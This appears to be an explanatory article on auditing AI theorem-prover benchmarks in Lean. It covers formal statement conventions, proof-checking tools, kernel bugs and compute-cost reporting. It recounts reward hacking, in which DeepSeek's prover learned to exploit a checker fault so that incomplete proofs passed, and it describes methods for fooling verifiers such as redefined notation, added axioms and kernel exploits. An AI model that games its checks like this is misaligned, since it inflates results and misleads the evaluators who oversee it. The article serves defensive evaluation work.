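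According to the paper's abstract, correcting the benchmark raised the best score from 40% to 70%, but with the same translator and prover, the score rose from 49% to 70%. The 70% also comes from v2s, which may supply the answers, so the 61.5% on v2c is a better estimate of how the pipeline would do with the contests' own wording.

### Leaving the answer blank

*IMO Lean formalization conventions* illustrates a blank answer with a joke problem from an imaginary 1637 IMO, based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The problem is to find all exponents n for which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. The Lean file leaves out the definition of `answer`, which has to be a set of natural numbers, and the proof that `answer` equals the set of exponents for which a solution exists.

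A good solution would define `answer` as {1, 2} and then prove Fermat's theorem. Lean would also accept a useless solution that copies the description of the set into `answer` and finishes with `rfl`, a tactic that proves something equals itself.

Restricting the type of answer doesn't close this loophole. Even if a problem asks for a single number, Lean allows an expression meaning "the smallest number with this property", which repeats the question. Requiring digits would prevent that, but it wouldn't work when the answer is a family of functions or a condition. In v2c, for example, the answer to the second part of the 1983 IMO problem is a condition on the sides of a triangle. The right answer is that all three sides are equal, but a system could submit the original equation instead.

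Myers's conventions therefore require a person to inspect the answer. For most problems this takes seconds, since an answer like {1, 2} is easy to tell from a copy of the question. But a formula may simplify the question without fully solving it, and then the inspector has to make the same kind of judgement as an IMO marker.

Eric Wieser suggested another format in the discussion that Myers started. It defines the question as a statement that depends on a proposed answer, and the solver has to supply an answer that makes the statement true. This lets people prove two versions of a problem equivalent without knowing the answer. Myers objected that the format makes some statements less natural in Lean. It also needs a person to check the answer.

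In mid-2025, PutnamBench's leaderboard for systems that find their own answers was still empty, as Tatanov noted in the discussion of Myers's IMO 2025 statements. Jason Rute replied that the developers of Kimina-Prover had trained it to fill in the answer and then prove that answer correct.

A translator can also reveal the answer to the prover. When Ospanov and colleagues asked OpenAI's o4-mini to translate Problem 2 of the 1960 IMO, which asks for the values of x that satisfy an inequality, the model solved the problem and wrote the solution into the Lean statement. This is legitimate in a test of the whole system, but the prover then does less of the work than its developers might claim.

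### Myers's conventions

Myers published his conventions in January 2025, along with Lean statements of past IMO problems in a collection called IMOLean. The main principle is that a formal statement should ask for everything that a contestant has to find or prove, and should give no extra help. Many of the detailed rules prevent particular mistakes:

| Part of the problem | Rule | Mistake it prevents |
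|---|---|---|
| Answer | Leave it blank, in a separate definition | Telling the solver what to prove |
| Largest or smallest value | Require proof that some case reaches it | Asking only for a bound |
| Division and subtraction | Add conditions or change the number type where necessary | Asking about junk values |
| Functions | Define them only for the inputs in the problem | Adding values that the problem doesn't mention |
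| Games | Let a strategy use only information that the player has | Letting the player see hidden facts |
| Comments | Remove them before giving the file to an AI | Explaining how the Lean matches the English |

Under the conventions, authors should also use Mathlib's definitions for standard concepts and write separate definitions for concepts specific to one problem. Each of AlphaProof's 2024 statements had to fit into a single theorem. Myers thinks this is why Google DeepMind's experts could not formalize the snail problem, Problem 5, on the first day. He considers it quite straightforward to translate with separate definitions for the board, the monsters and the strategies.

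Even a formal statement that is easy to write can be wrong. The surest test is to formalize a human solution as well, because a missing condition or a wrong definition usually blocks the proof. This is a lot of work for many problems in combinatorics and geometry, so Myers suggests using checklists of common errors and having several people compare the formal statement with the original problem word by word, in both directions.

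Such comparisons find errors. When Myers compared his statements with those in Compfiles, he noticed that its version of Problem 5 from 2020 omitted the conditions that a pair of cards means two different cards and that a collection of cards can't be empty. He thought the two versions were easy to prove equivalent, but Renshaw corrected the file anyway. A later contribution to Compfiles left the word "composite" out of a 2023 problem, and Renshaw missed the omission when he reviewed it.

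### Why use the same statements?

Two correct formal statements of the same problem can differ in difficulty. The first problem of the 2025 IMO is about lines and points in the plane. In the discussion of Myers's statements, Ralph Furman wondered whether a version with natural numbers would be easier to solve than one with real coordinates.

Developers who write their own statements can exploit such differences. In *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025), Kevin Buzzard warned that AI teams might privately test different versions of a statement until they found one their system could make progress on. An outsider who saw only the final statement and proof could not tell that this had happened. Buzzard had asked the 2025 IMO organisers for an official Lean translation, but they had not replied.

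The shared set Myers called for would be public and follow conventions the Lean community had agreed on in advance, but it did not have to be his own. He did not criticize developers for avoiding comparison if their systems read the problems in English and use Lean only internally. But he thought these developers should also test the Lean component on neutral statements, and that referees should ask for this before accepting a paper.

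A shared set of formal statements has to be written for a particular version of Mathlib, which may put provers trained on the names and tactics of an older version at a disadvantage. Fixing an old version well in advance would avoid this, but would prevent entrants from using later improvements to the library. Myers suggested announcing a recent version shortly before the contest, since a useful prover should be able to adapt.

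A single consistent style also differs from ordinary use, because mathematicians will state their problems in many ways. *IMO Lean formalization conventions* accepts this and recommends that practical assistants learn to handle a wide range of styles. Developers can still use their own statements alongside the shared ones, and if they report both results, the difference will show how much their wording helped.

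## When does a proof that passes the checker count?

Even when everyone agrees on a formal statement, "Lean accepted the proof" can mean either that Lean compiled a file without reporting an error or that its kernel checked a complete proof of the benchmark's statement. Usually both are true, but in 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published results that included proofs for which only the first was true.

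### What the kernel guarantees

If the kernel has no bugs, any theorem it accepts follows from the definitions and axioms loaded at that point. But a careless or dishonest person writing the file can change those definitions and axioms. In the discussion that began with Jiang (2025), *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, David Xu posted a file that proves √2 = 2 by first redefining the notation so that √x means x. The kernel is right to accept the proof, because the statement it receives amounts to 2 = 2. A file could also add the contest problem's claim as an axiom. The placeholder `sorry` similarly fills a gap with an axiom that proves anything.

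### What an evaluator has to check

An evaluator therefore has to compare the submitted theorem with the original, including every definition it depends on. Comparing the text is not enough, because Xu's theorem looks exactly like a claim about the real square root.

The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those that enter through a lemma, so it should reveal any remaining `sorry`. Ordinary proofs in Mathlib use at most three axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. The third makes related objects equal when a proof groups objects by some relation, as in arithmetic with remainders.

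Some proofs also use `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a calculation by running compiled code. The kernel doesn't check the calculation, so the proof relies on an extra axiom. Jason Rute, a researcher on AI for mathematics, warned in Jiang's discussion that careless use of the tactic can prove a contradiction. Benchmarks need a rule on whether to accept such proofs, and the checking tool SafeVerify rejects them.

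Finally, the evaluator should recheck the finished file in a clean copy of Lean, separate from the one the system used for its search, because the search copy may accept proofs that standard Lean would reject. While AlphaProof worked on one subgoal, for example, its version of Lean closed the others with a private placeholder axiom. A second private axiom let AlphaProof switch from proving a statement to disproving it. The developers had also modified Lean for speed and stability, including by capping the size of whole numbers.

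Hubert and colleagues checked every finished proof and disproof by running the standard Lean command-line program on a file containing the complete theorem and AlphaProof's proof. A custom command confirmed that the proof used only the three usual axioms. These checks rule out artifacts of the search, but they still rely on a single kernel. Hubert and colleagues do not describe a separate comparison of the theorem with a reference statement, though AlphaProof needed one less than most systems because it supplied only tactics for a given theorem, not whole files.

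### Independent checking tools

Three tools automate much of this work:

| Tool | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| lean4checker | Sends every theorem and definition in a compiled file through the kernel again | A changed statement, an extra axiom or a missing theorem |
| SafeVerify | Does the same, then compares the file with a reference file and allows only the three usual axioms | Harm that the submitted code does to other files while it compiles |
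| Comparator | Builds both files in a sandbox, compares the statements and all the definitions behind them, and checks the axioms and the proof | Bugs in the sandbox or the kernel |

lean4checker protects against code that adds a theorem to Lean's records without a proper check. But it reads compiled files without validating their format, so Lean's guide to validating proofs warns that an attacker could craft a corrupt file to fool it.

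*SafeVerify* builds on lean4checker. It checks that each theorem in the reference file appears in the submission with the same name and statement. When its pseudonymous developer, GasStationManager, ran it on Xu's file, SafeVerify reported that the submitted theorem didn't match. By default it does not recheck imported libraries, and its documentation recommends compiling suspicious files in a sandbox first. PutnamBench has used it to verify some of the results on its leaderboard.

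The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, created *Comparator* to support the AIMO Prize competitions. Comparator never loads the compiled files directly, because they could be used in an attack. Users must avoid compiling the submission beforehand, since the submitted code could alter the reference file and change what counts as a correct proof. If a problem leaves the answer for the solver to fill in, Comparator checks only that the answer has the right type and passes the kernel, so a person still has to inspect it.

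In December 2025, Rute called Comparator a beta version at best and encouraged people to test it (*Does anyone use Comparator?*). Two months later, a developer described a home-made checker that searched files for 19 forbidden words such as `sorry`, and the mathematician Johan Commelin replied that Comparator was the recommended way to verify AI-generated proofs. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* now runs Comparator automatically on every submission. Entrants write their proofs in their own files and leave the benchmark statement and the checker's settings unchanged (*lean eval*).

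These tools can also be too strict. Rute noted in November 2025 that all of them sometimes reject a proof over a tiny difference in syntax. Rute's May 2025 requirements for a better checker allowed a few false rejections but called for treating a false acceptance as seriously as a kernel bug. This balance is sensible for benchmarks, because developers can fix and resubmit a wrongly rejected proof, whereas a wrongly accepted one may go unnoticed.

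### How DeepSeek's scores changed

At the end of April 2025, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) reported that its large model had proved 49 of PutnamBench's 658 statements with up to 1,024 attempts at each. A much smaller model had proved 13 others, for a total of 62. The paper called this an unexpected case of skill discovery, because the small model often used an unusual technique for reasoning about the sizes of finite sets. It gave two examples in an appendix.

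The next day, Wang Jingting pointed out in Jiang's discussion that neither example seemed to prove anything substantial. Rute agreed and added that the proof ignored most of the problem's assumptions. Pietro Monticone then ran both in DeepSeek's version of Lean and confirmed that they were incomplete.

The fault was in the part of Lean that processes files and reports problems. In the old version that DeepSeek used, certain incomplete proofs produced no error and no warning about a gap. Lean never added the theorem to its records, so the kernel had not approved these proofs. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous DeepSeek prover, said that its checking software relied on Lean's messages and that the new prover's software probably did too. Rute (2025) reports in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that newer versions of Lean had already fixed the fault.

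During reinforcement learning, the model received a reward of 1 for each proof the software accepted and 0 otherwise, so a trick that passed earned the same reward as a real proof. Thomas Zhu, who investigated the fault, at first thought much of it was coincidence. He changed his mind because the small model had used the technique "completely out of the blue", and the technique turned out to have helped trigger the fault.

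The corrections differ in both size and cause:

| Result | First version | Corrected | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench, large model | 49 | 47 | Two faulty formal statements |
| PutnamBench, extra problems from the small model | 13 | Several invalid | Checking fault |
| miniF2F, validation half | 222 of 244 | 221 of 244 | Checking fault |
| miniF2F, test half | 217 of 244 | 217 of 244 | No change |

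The large model's score fell from 49 to 47 when George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, corrected two formal statements that were much easier than the original problems. The checking fault did not cause the drop, since all 49 proofs passed when he ran SafeVerify on them in June 2025. Later work, including *Goedel-Prover-V2*, uses 47.

The checking fault affected the small model's results more. By August, Ren and colleagues had revised their paper to acknowledge that several of this model's PutnamBench proofs had passed because of the fault. If all 13 of its extra proofs were invalid, the combined total should have been 49 rather than 62, an overstatement of about a quarter.

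Volunteers rechecked the 439 miniF2F proofs that DeepSeek had published and found one invalid, in the validation half, which DeepSeek later removed. DeepSeek's main claim of 88.9% was for the test half and did not change. The revised paper lowered one of the large model's validation scores from 18 out of 18 to 17, which suggests that the large model had also exploited the fault at least once.

Rute considered which checks would have caught the problem. Compiling the files would not have been enough, because Lean reported no error. Running lean4checker on its own would not have been enough either, because the theorem was missing from the compiled file and so could not be rechecked. `#print axioms` would have exposed the fault almost by accident, by returning an error that the theorem didn't exist. A comparison with a reference file would also have shown that it was missing.

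`#print axioms` is not reliable on its own either. Zhu found that in a newer version of Lean it could report no axioms for a theorem that contained `sorry`, although compiling the file did produce an error. An evaluator who both compiled the file and listed the axioms would have caught either fault.

### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two that could make it accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that exploiting this bug required running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect Comparator.

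The second bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. The file contained no `sorry`. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and the developers had a fix within an hour. This account comes from the Lean team's postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

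The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the second bug could get past Comparator. Comparator can run nanoda, an independently written kernel, as an extra check, and nanoda did not have the same bug. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and a different one in nanoda. A second kernel therefore protects better against accidents than against a deliberate attack, since an honest proof is unlikely to trigger two unrelated bugs.

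Ordinary proofs in algebra or number theory are unlikely to have triggered either bug. But a system trained against a checker might learn to exploit one, as DeepSeek's system did with a simpler bug, so it is worth rerunning important proofs on the repaired kernel. This is possible only if the developers publish the proofs, and it can take work. When a participant in Jiang's discussion tried DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs in a newer version of Lean, 73 failed, mostly because of renamed library theorems rather than mathematical errors.

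### Proofs that people can't follow

A proof can pass every check and still be almost impossible to read. One proof that Ren and colleagues printed takes up about nine pages. Floris van Doorn quoted a passage that repeatedly proves the same facts, such as p = 2. He joked that the model had certainly learned to break proofs into small steps, but he also found its proofs impressive compared with earlier ones, which mostly seemed to give `nlinarith` two useful facts.

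Proofs have since become longer. AxiomProver, from the company Axiom Math, solved Problem B5 of the 2025 Putnam with 1,495 lines of Lean containing 66 theorems and 1,967 tactics. Problem B1 involves the centre of the circle through three points. According to a company blog post quoted in *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025* (Zhao, 2026), the company's mathematicians had to draw a diagram to follow the proof, although the program had never drawn one.

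Length is only a rough guide to readability. AlphaProof's proof of the 2020 inequality is two tactics long, but most of the argument is hidden inside `nlinarith`. A much longer proof can be easier to follow if it consists of short lemmas with clear statements.

An ugly proof should score as much as an elegant one on a formal benchmark, because the score counts the statements a system has proved, and both proofs establish their statements equally firmly. Deducting points for style would also bring back the disputes between human markers that formal proof was supposed to avoid. Clarity does matter when people mark a solution written in ordinary language, because they can't give full marks to an argument they don't understand.

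Readability matters much more in mathematics, where people want to know why a result is true and whether the method works elsewhere. In the discussion that Zhao opened, Joseph Myers argued that new contest problems remain scientifically useful even when a system is likely to solve them all, because researchers can compare its approaches with those of human contestants. He suggested having several systems attempt each problem many times and counting how often each approach appears. This requires Lean code that is readable enough for someone to identify the approach.

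Readable proofs also make a score easier to audit. Wang found DeepSeek's invalid proofs by reading them, and Tsoukalas found the two faulty PutnamBench statements while reading the formal proofs alongside informal ones. Both kinds of error would have been harder to spot in a thousand lines of repetitive Lean.

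## How much computation and how many attempts lie behind a score?

A problem counts as solved on a benchmark whether the accepted proof came from the first attempt or the thousandth. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had up to 1,024 attempts at each PutnamBench problem, while some newer systems make a single attempt that can run for days. To compare their scores, readers need to know how much computation each system used.

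### Pass@k

Developers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Nobody knows p, so developers run n attempts, count the c that succeed, and use the standard estimator:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k failures, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain no success. Moalla and colleagues used this formula with 16 runs of their agent, h1, on each of several problems.

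Suppose 2 of 64 attempts succeed. Then pass@1 is 2/64, or about 3%. A set of 32 of these attempts contains no success only if both successes are among the 32 left out, which happens in (32/64) × (31/63), or 24.6%, of cases, so pass@32 is about 75%. A developer could truthfully report either 3% or 75% for the same prover on the same problem. These estimates are also rough, because two successes in 64 are compatible with a per-attempt success probability p anywhere from 0.4% to 11%, which would put pass@32 between 11% and 97%.

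A prover's pass@k on a benchmark is its average chance of solving a problem within k attempts, and the ranking of provers can change as k grows. Suppose prover A always solves the same 40 of 100 problems and never solves the others, while prover B has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. With one attempt, A leads by 40% to 10%. With five, B is just ahead at 41%, and with 32 it reaches 97%.

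A large k can also hide a real difference between systems. On six open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, h1 had an average success rate of 69% with one attempt, compared with 36% for the basic agent in Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus. With ten attempts, the rates were 83% and 82%.

### What counts as an attempt?

The formula works best for models that write a whole proof in one go. Lean checks the proof, and the next attempt starts from scratch. But this is a poor way to use a general-purpose model. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) tested several on 100 PutnamBench problems in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, and each model solved only about 5% with 20 attempts per problem.

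AlphaProof builds its proofs step by step, and one attempt is an entire search. Hubert and colleagues tracked its progress in training with searches of 4,000 simulations each. If the network suggests six tactics at each new state, one such search tries roughly 24,000 tactics. AlphaProof can also divide a larger compute budget among several independent searches, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of the computation used.

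Agents make the word "attempt" even vaguer, because they write a proof, read Lean's error messages and revise, often many times. Requena and colleagues allow their agent, AxProverBase, 50 rounds of revision and count the whole session as one attempt. With Claude Opus 4.5, it solved 54.7% of PutnamBench at pass@1. Hilbert, which breaks theorems into smaller ones, solved 55.9% at pass@1 but used 1,880 million tokens per problem, about 450 times AxProverBase's 4.2 million.

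Some agents have no limit on rounds. In one successful h1 attempt, the model summarised its progress and started afresh 1,123 times. Another attempt took 95 hours.

Restarts also make scores harder to interpret. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public proving service that runs the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. With one run per problem, the service solved 85.7% of PutnamBench. When a run failed, a new one started from the saved file and notes, which eventually raised the score to 99.7%. On 24 recent contest problems, the first runs solved 5 and later runs brought the total to 22. The later runs inherited partial proofs, so they were not independent attempts and the pass@k formula doesn't apply to them. Reporting the first-run and final scores separately, as the paper does for PutnamBench, is much clearer than reporting only the final score.

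### One long attempt or several short ones?

Whether to extend an attempt or start another depends on how costs vary between attempts. Moalla and colleagues give the example of an agent with an 80% chance of finding a proof for $1, a 10% chance of finding one for $100, and a 10% chance of spending $100 and failing. A single attempt succeeds 90% of the time and costs $20.80 on average. Running two attempts in parallel and stopping both at the first proof succeeds 99% of the time and costs $9.92 on average, because one attempt usually succeeds quickly and the other is stopped before it becomes expensive.

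In their own measurements, a single long attempt was better value than repeated attempts, up to a point. On five of the Erdős problems, single long attempts by h1 reached an average success rate of 82.5% at a cost of $138 per problem, including failures. Groups of three attempts cost $202 per problem to reach the same rate. With more money, though, repeated attempts reached higher success rates than any single attempt.

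A program can also make this choice during the search. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that uses the failed attempts so far to estimate the cost and chance of success of another. It then either continues or starts again with a new plan. On part of PutnamBench, the controller cut costs by 28.2% on average without lowering the score.

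### Which unit to use

| Unit | Best for comparing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Models of similar size that write whole proofs | Ignores the length of each sample |
| Simulations | Versions of the same search program | Another program may do more work in each one |
| Tokens | Agents that run the same model | Some tokens cost far more than others |
| Chip time | Systems on the same hardware | Outsiders rarely know it for commercial models |
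| Dollars | Systems that run different models | Prices change |
| Wall-clock time | Contest entries, or tools whose users are waiting | Extra chips can shorten it |

Total token counts can be badly misleading. When an agent resends a long conversation to its model, the provider can reuse stored work on the earlier part and charges much less for those cached tokens. Moalla and colleagues compared h1 and AxProverBase, both running Gemini 3 Flash, on 51 problems that only h1 solved. h1 used about 24 million tokens per problem and AxProverBase about 10 million. But at list prices, h1's tokens cost about $5 and AxProverBase's about $20, because most of h1's were cached input and most of AxProverBase's were newly written output.

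A cost in dollars takes this difference into account, but it also depends on how people pay. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports that 32 formalization problems cost less than $5 each on a flat-rate subscription and would have cost about $29 each at the provider's metered rates. The paper also estimates that the prover Seed-Prover 1.5's budget of ten days on an Nvidia H20 chip per problem is worth about $168. The table in *EUREKA* gives an outside estimate of $300 for the same prover.

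One system can prove more theorems than another in the same time but cost more per proof. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) describes an agent limited to four hours per problem. Moalla and colleagues compared it with h1 on 23 graduate-level theorems, using the same model and time limit for both. MerLean-Prover proved nine and h1 proved eight, but MerLean-Prover cost $101 per success and h1 cost $18. MerLean-Prover rereads large amounts of cached text, which is fast but still adds to the cost.

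A benchmark can also limit some users by money and others by computing time. *Compile-Gated Lean Proof Refactoring with Enterprise Agent Practices* (2026) describes one such benchmark for rewriting existing Lean proofs. Users of closed models can spend $3 on each of 60 problems, while users of open-weight models get four A100 chips for 48 hours in total. The two limits are equal if an A100 costs about 94 cents an hour, so a change in rental prices would favour one group.

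### AlphaProof at four budgets

Hubert and colleagues published AlphaProof's scores at four levels of computation. The first two rows use search alone, and the last two add TTRL, the extra training on variants of a problem. The three middle columns give the formal-imo score by subject.

| Average budget per problem | formal-imo | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics | PutnamBench test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
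| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% | 56.1% |

The largest budget is 360,000 times the smallest. On formal-imo, each tenfold increase added about 4 or 5 percentage points, so every further problem became much more expensive:

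| Increase in budget | Extra formal-imo problems | Extra TPU-days for each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours | 27 | 5 |
| 12 TPU-hours to 50 TPU-days | 26 | 490 |
| 50 to 500 TPU-days | 11 | 10,000 |

More computation helped AlphaProof more in some subjects than in others. With two TPU-minutes it did better at algebra than at number theory, but with 12 TPU-hours it did better at number theory. In combinatorics it solved only about seven more problems with the largest budget than with the smallest.

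Scores don't always rise with more computation. On the 20 geometry problems in the Putnam test set, Hubert and colleagues report 39.5% with 12 TPU-hours of search, 30% with 50 TPU-days of test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) and 35% with 500 TPU-days. Each problem is worth 5 percentage points, so the differences may be due to chance. The developers also changed the method, testing the network after TTRL with a search of only 4,000 simulations.

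Each budget is the average computing time per problem. AlphaProof stops working on a problem once it has a proof, so the hardest problems probably received much more than 500 TPU-days each.

### Testing that costs more than training

Testing AlphaProof once on 258 past IMO problems took an average of 500 TPU-days per problem, or 129,000 in total. That is more than the roughly 80,000 TPU-days its main training took. The Putnam test set took another 94,500. Together, the two tests used more computation than the main training and the machine translation of the training problems, which took 180,000 TPU-days combined.

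The published compute budgets leave out training. This is reasonable for someone who already has the trained system and wants to know how much computation the next proof will take. It is less fair when comparing the system with one that had no special training, because training can replace computation at test time. The finished AlphaProof network solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 simulations, which earlier versions could not do even with far more search.

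Reporting training and test computation separately is clearer than adding a share of the training computation to each problem, because that share depends on how much people use the system. Training that took 180,000 TPU-days adds about 700 TPU-days per problem if divided among the 258 formal-imo problems, but only about four TPU-hours if divided among a million. Agents such as h1 and EUREKA also depend on training computation that is easy to overlook, since they use language models that companies trained at great expense for many other purposes.

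TTRL makes it hard to separate training from testing. Developers normally finish training a network before they test it, but with TTRL, AlphaProof's network keeps changing during the test. Hubert and colleagues list 2.5 million training steps for TTRL, compared with 1 million for the main training. The scores at 50 and 500 TPU-days therefore measure further training and search together, whereas the two lower scores measure a fixed network.

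The benchmark runs also applied TTRL to many problems at once, with all their variants in a shared pool. Learning from variants of one IMO problem could therefore have helped AlphaProof solve another. A user with a single problem would not get that help, so the benchmark rate may overstate AlphaProof's chance of solving it.

The extra training was not cheating, because the procedure did not need the solutions to the test problems and Lean checked every proof that AlphaProof learned from. But developers should count this training as part of the test budget, as Hubert and colleagues did, and say whether the system worked on the problems separately or together.

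### What recent provers cost

For most trained provers of 2025, developers reported the number of attempts or the amount of chip time. For the agents of 2026, developers more often report a price, although some still give none of these figures. The table shows published costs per PutnamBench problem, collected mainly by Moalla and colleagues and by Ganguly and colleagues. Humanfia is another simple agent, and NEAR AI is a company whose agent runs DeepSeek models.

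| System | Solved | Cost per problem | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Prover 1.5, December 2025 | 86.5% | $168 or $300 | Outside estimates from chip time |
| Aleph Prover, December 2025 | 94.8% | $54 | Solved problems only |
| AxProverBase, February 2026 | 54.7% | $12.60 | Average over several benchmarks, including failures |
| Goedel-Architect, June 2026 | 75.6% | $0.44 | Total spending divided by 672 |
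| Goedel-Architect with written proofs | 88.8% | $1.47 | Total spending divided by 672 |
| Aleph Prover, August 2026 | 100% | $74 | Leaves out attempts before repairs to the statements |
| Humanfia with GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | $44.50 | Average over the benchmark |
| h1 with GPT-5.5, October 2026 | 99.7% | $9.17 | All problems, including failures |
| NEAR AI | 100% | $0.17 | DeepSeek's earlier prices; $0.49 at November's off-peak prices |
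| EUREKA, November 2026 | 99.7% | $0.17 | Every run, at DeepSeek's off-peak prices |

The reported cost of solving nearly all of PutnamBench fell from $74 to 17 cents between August and November 2026. This is a very large drop, even allowing generously for the different accounting. Some of it may have occurred because the newer models' training data contained solutions, which would make the problems easier and cheaper to solve.

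The last column matters because failed runs use much of the budget. Across its eight benchmarks, EUREKA spent 58% of its budget on runs that produced a proof, 15% on earlier failed runs on problems it later solved, and 27% on problems it never solved. A cost figure that covered only the successful runs would omit 42% of the spending.

The last few problems can also account for a large share of the cost. h1 with GPT-5.5 solved 670 of the 672 problems for about $6,160. Moalla and colleagues then ran eight more attempts on each of the remaining two. Seven succeeded on one problem and one on the other. They estimate that these attempts would have added $5,839 even if all attempts at a problem had stopped at the first proof, raising the average cost per problem from $9.17 to $17.86. One of the two problem statements had also been corrected since the first run.

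Readers should also check that a cost and a score come from the same run. The usual cost figure for Hilbert, about $244 per problem, is an outside estimate for its single-attempt run, which solved 55.9% of problems. That figure often appears in tables beside Hilbert's best score of 70%, which came from a many-attempt run whose cost nobody recorded.

### Comparing whole curves

Developers can publish a curve that shows how the score rises with spending, rather than one score at one cost. Moalla and colleagues set a spending limit B and count the problems that a system solved for B or less. They then average the cost over all problems, capping each problem's cost at B, and repeat the calculation for other limits. If developers record when the system finds each proof, they can draw the whole curve from a single long run.

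The spending limit per problem can differ greatly from the average cost. EUREKA would have solved 64% of PutnamBench with a limit of 10 cents per problem and 80% with a limit of 18 cents. It solved 99.7% at an average cost of only 17 cents per problem, because most problems were cheap and a few cost far more.

Curves show where systems change places. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 with two models on the full PutnamBench:

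| Share solved | Average cost with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average cost with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 95.5% | $6.32 | $6.63 |
| 99.7% | $11.44 | $9.17 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly cheaper up to the first level, and GPT-5.5 was clearly cheaper at the second. Gemini would rank first at about $6.50 per problem, and GPT-5.5 at $9.20. The 31-cent difference in the first row could easily be chance, because each model was run only once. The gap was wider on a 100-problem subset, where the small model Leanstral 1.5 was the cheapest way to solve up to 72 problems, but Gemini 3.1 Pro went on to solve 99.

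The main argument for curves is that they stop developers from choosing the one budget at which their system looks best. They also avoid the need to define an attempt, and they let readers look up the score at a price they can afford. A fixed budget is simpler. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test that gave each of five AI systems $300 per problem on 68 open problems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, at about $10,000 per solution, and the others solved none. The test was even-handed, but it can't show whether another model would have caught up at $600, and *FrontierMath Erdős* calls for experiments with larger budgets.

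Curves can also mislead, because a price change moves the whole curve without changing how good the system is at mathematics. NEAR AI's costs nearly tripled when Ganguly and colleagues recalculated them at newer prices, although the proofs were the same. Developers can reduce this problem by publishing their counts of cached input, new input and output tokens, so that anyone can compare two systems at the same prices.

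A score estimated by cutting off a long run after the fact may also underrate a system. EUREKA instructed the model to keep going until it had a verified proof. If the model had been given a limit of 10 cents, it might have planned differently and solved more than 64%.

The end of a curve may not be the limit of what a model can do. On PutnamBench, h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash stopped at 89.0%, at $1.08 per problem, while GPT-5.5 needed $5.28 per problem to reach 87.5% but then continued to 99.7%. Two weeks later, EUREKA reached 99.7% with an updated version of DeepSeek V4 Flash.

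One accepted proof is enough to show that an AI system can prove a particular theorem, however much computation it took, so that claim doesn't need a curve. But a claim that one prover is better than another needs at least a comparison at the same budget, and preferably both curves, because it may be true at only some budgets.

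## Can results in different formal languages be compared?

Two provers with the same budget can still face different tasks if one writes Lean and the other writes Isabelle. miniF2F and PutnamBench both exist in several languages, but a score of 66% in one language may not be equivalent to 66% in another. The language affects how people state a problem, how much of the proof the software finds by itself, and how many similar proofs were in a model's training data.

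### What changes with the language

| Language | Logic | Main libraries | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Dependent type theory | Mathlib | Tactics such as `linarith` and `nlinarith` |
| Rocq | Dependent type theory | MathComp, Coquelicot, GeoCoq and others | Tactics such as `lia` and `nra`; CoqHammer |
| Isabelle | Higher-order logic | The HOL library and the Archive of Formal Proofs | Sledgehammer |
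| HOL Light | Higher-order logic | Its own core library | Tactics written in the programming language OCaml |
| Metamath | Usually set theory | set.mm | None in the finished proof, which lists every step |

Lean uses dependent type theory, in which a type can depend on a value or a condition. For example, Lean can treat the real numbers greater than 0 as a type of their own, called a subtype, and every variable of that type comes with a proof that it is positive. Isabelle's types are simpler, so an author usually writes x > 0 as a separate hypothesis. *PutnamBench* reports that its Lean statements use subtypes extensively and that some of those statements did not carry over directly to Isabelle.

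Simpler types make it easier to pass a goal to outside software. Isabelle's Sledgehammer picks library facts that look relevant, sends them with the goal to several automatic provers, and rebuilds any proof they find using Isabelle's own methods. CoqHammer does much the same for Rocq. In 2024, with two minutes per problem, Sledgehammer proved three PutnamBench problems and CoqHammer proved none. *PutnamBench* attributes the difference to Rocq's more complex logic, though CoqHammer had only 412 problems to try and Sledgehammer had 640.

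All three problems were about sets with a binary operation. One was to prove that a⋆(b⋆a) = b, given that (a⋆b)⋆a = b for all a and b. Replacing a with b⋆a in the assumption gives ((b⋆a)⋆b)⋆(b⋆a) = b. The assumption also gives (b⋆a)⋆b = a, so the left side is a⋆(b⋆a). A program can find such substitutions by searching.

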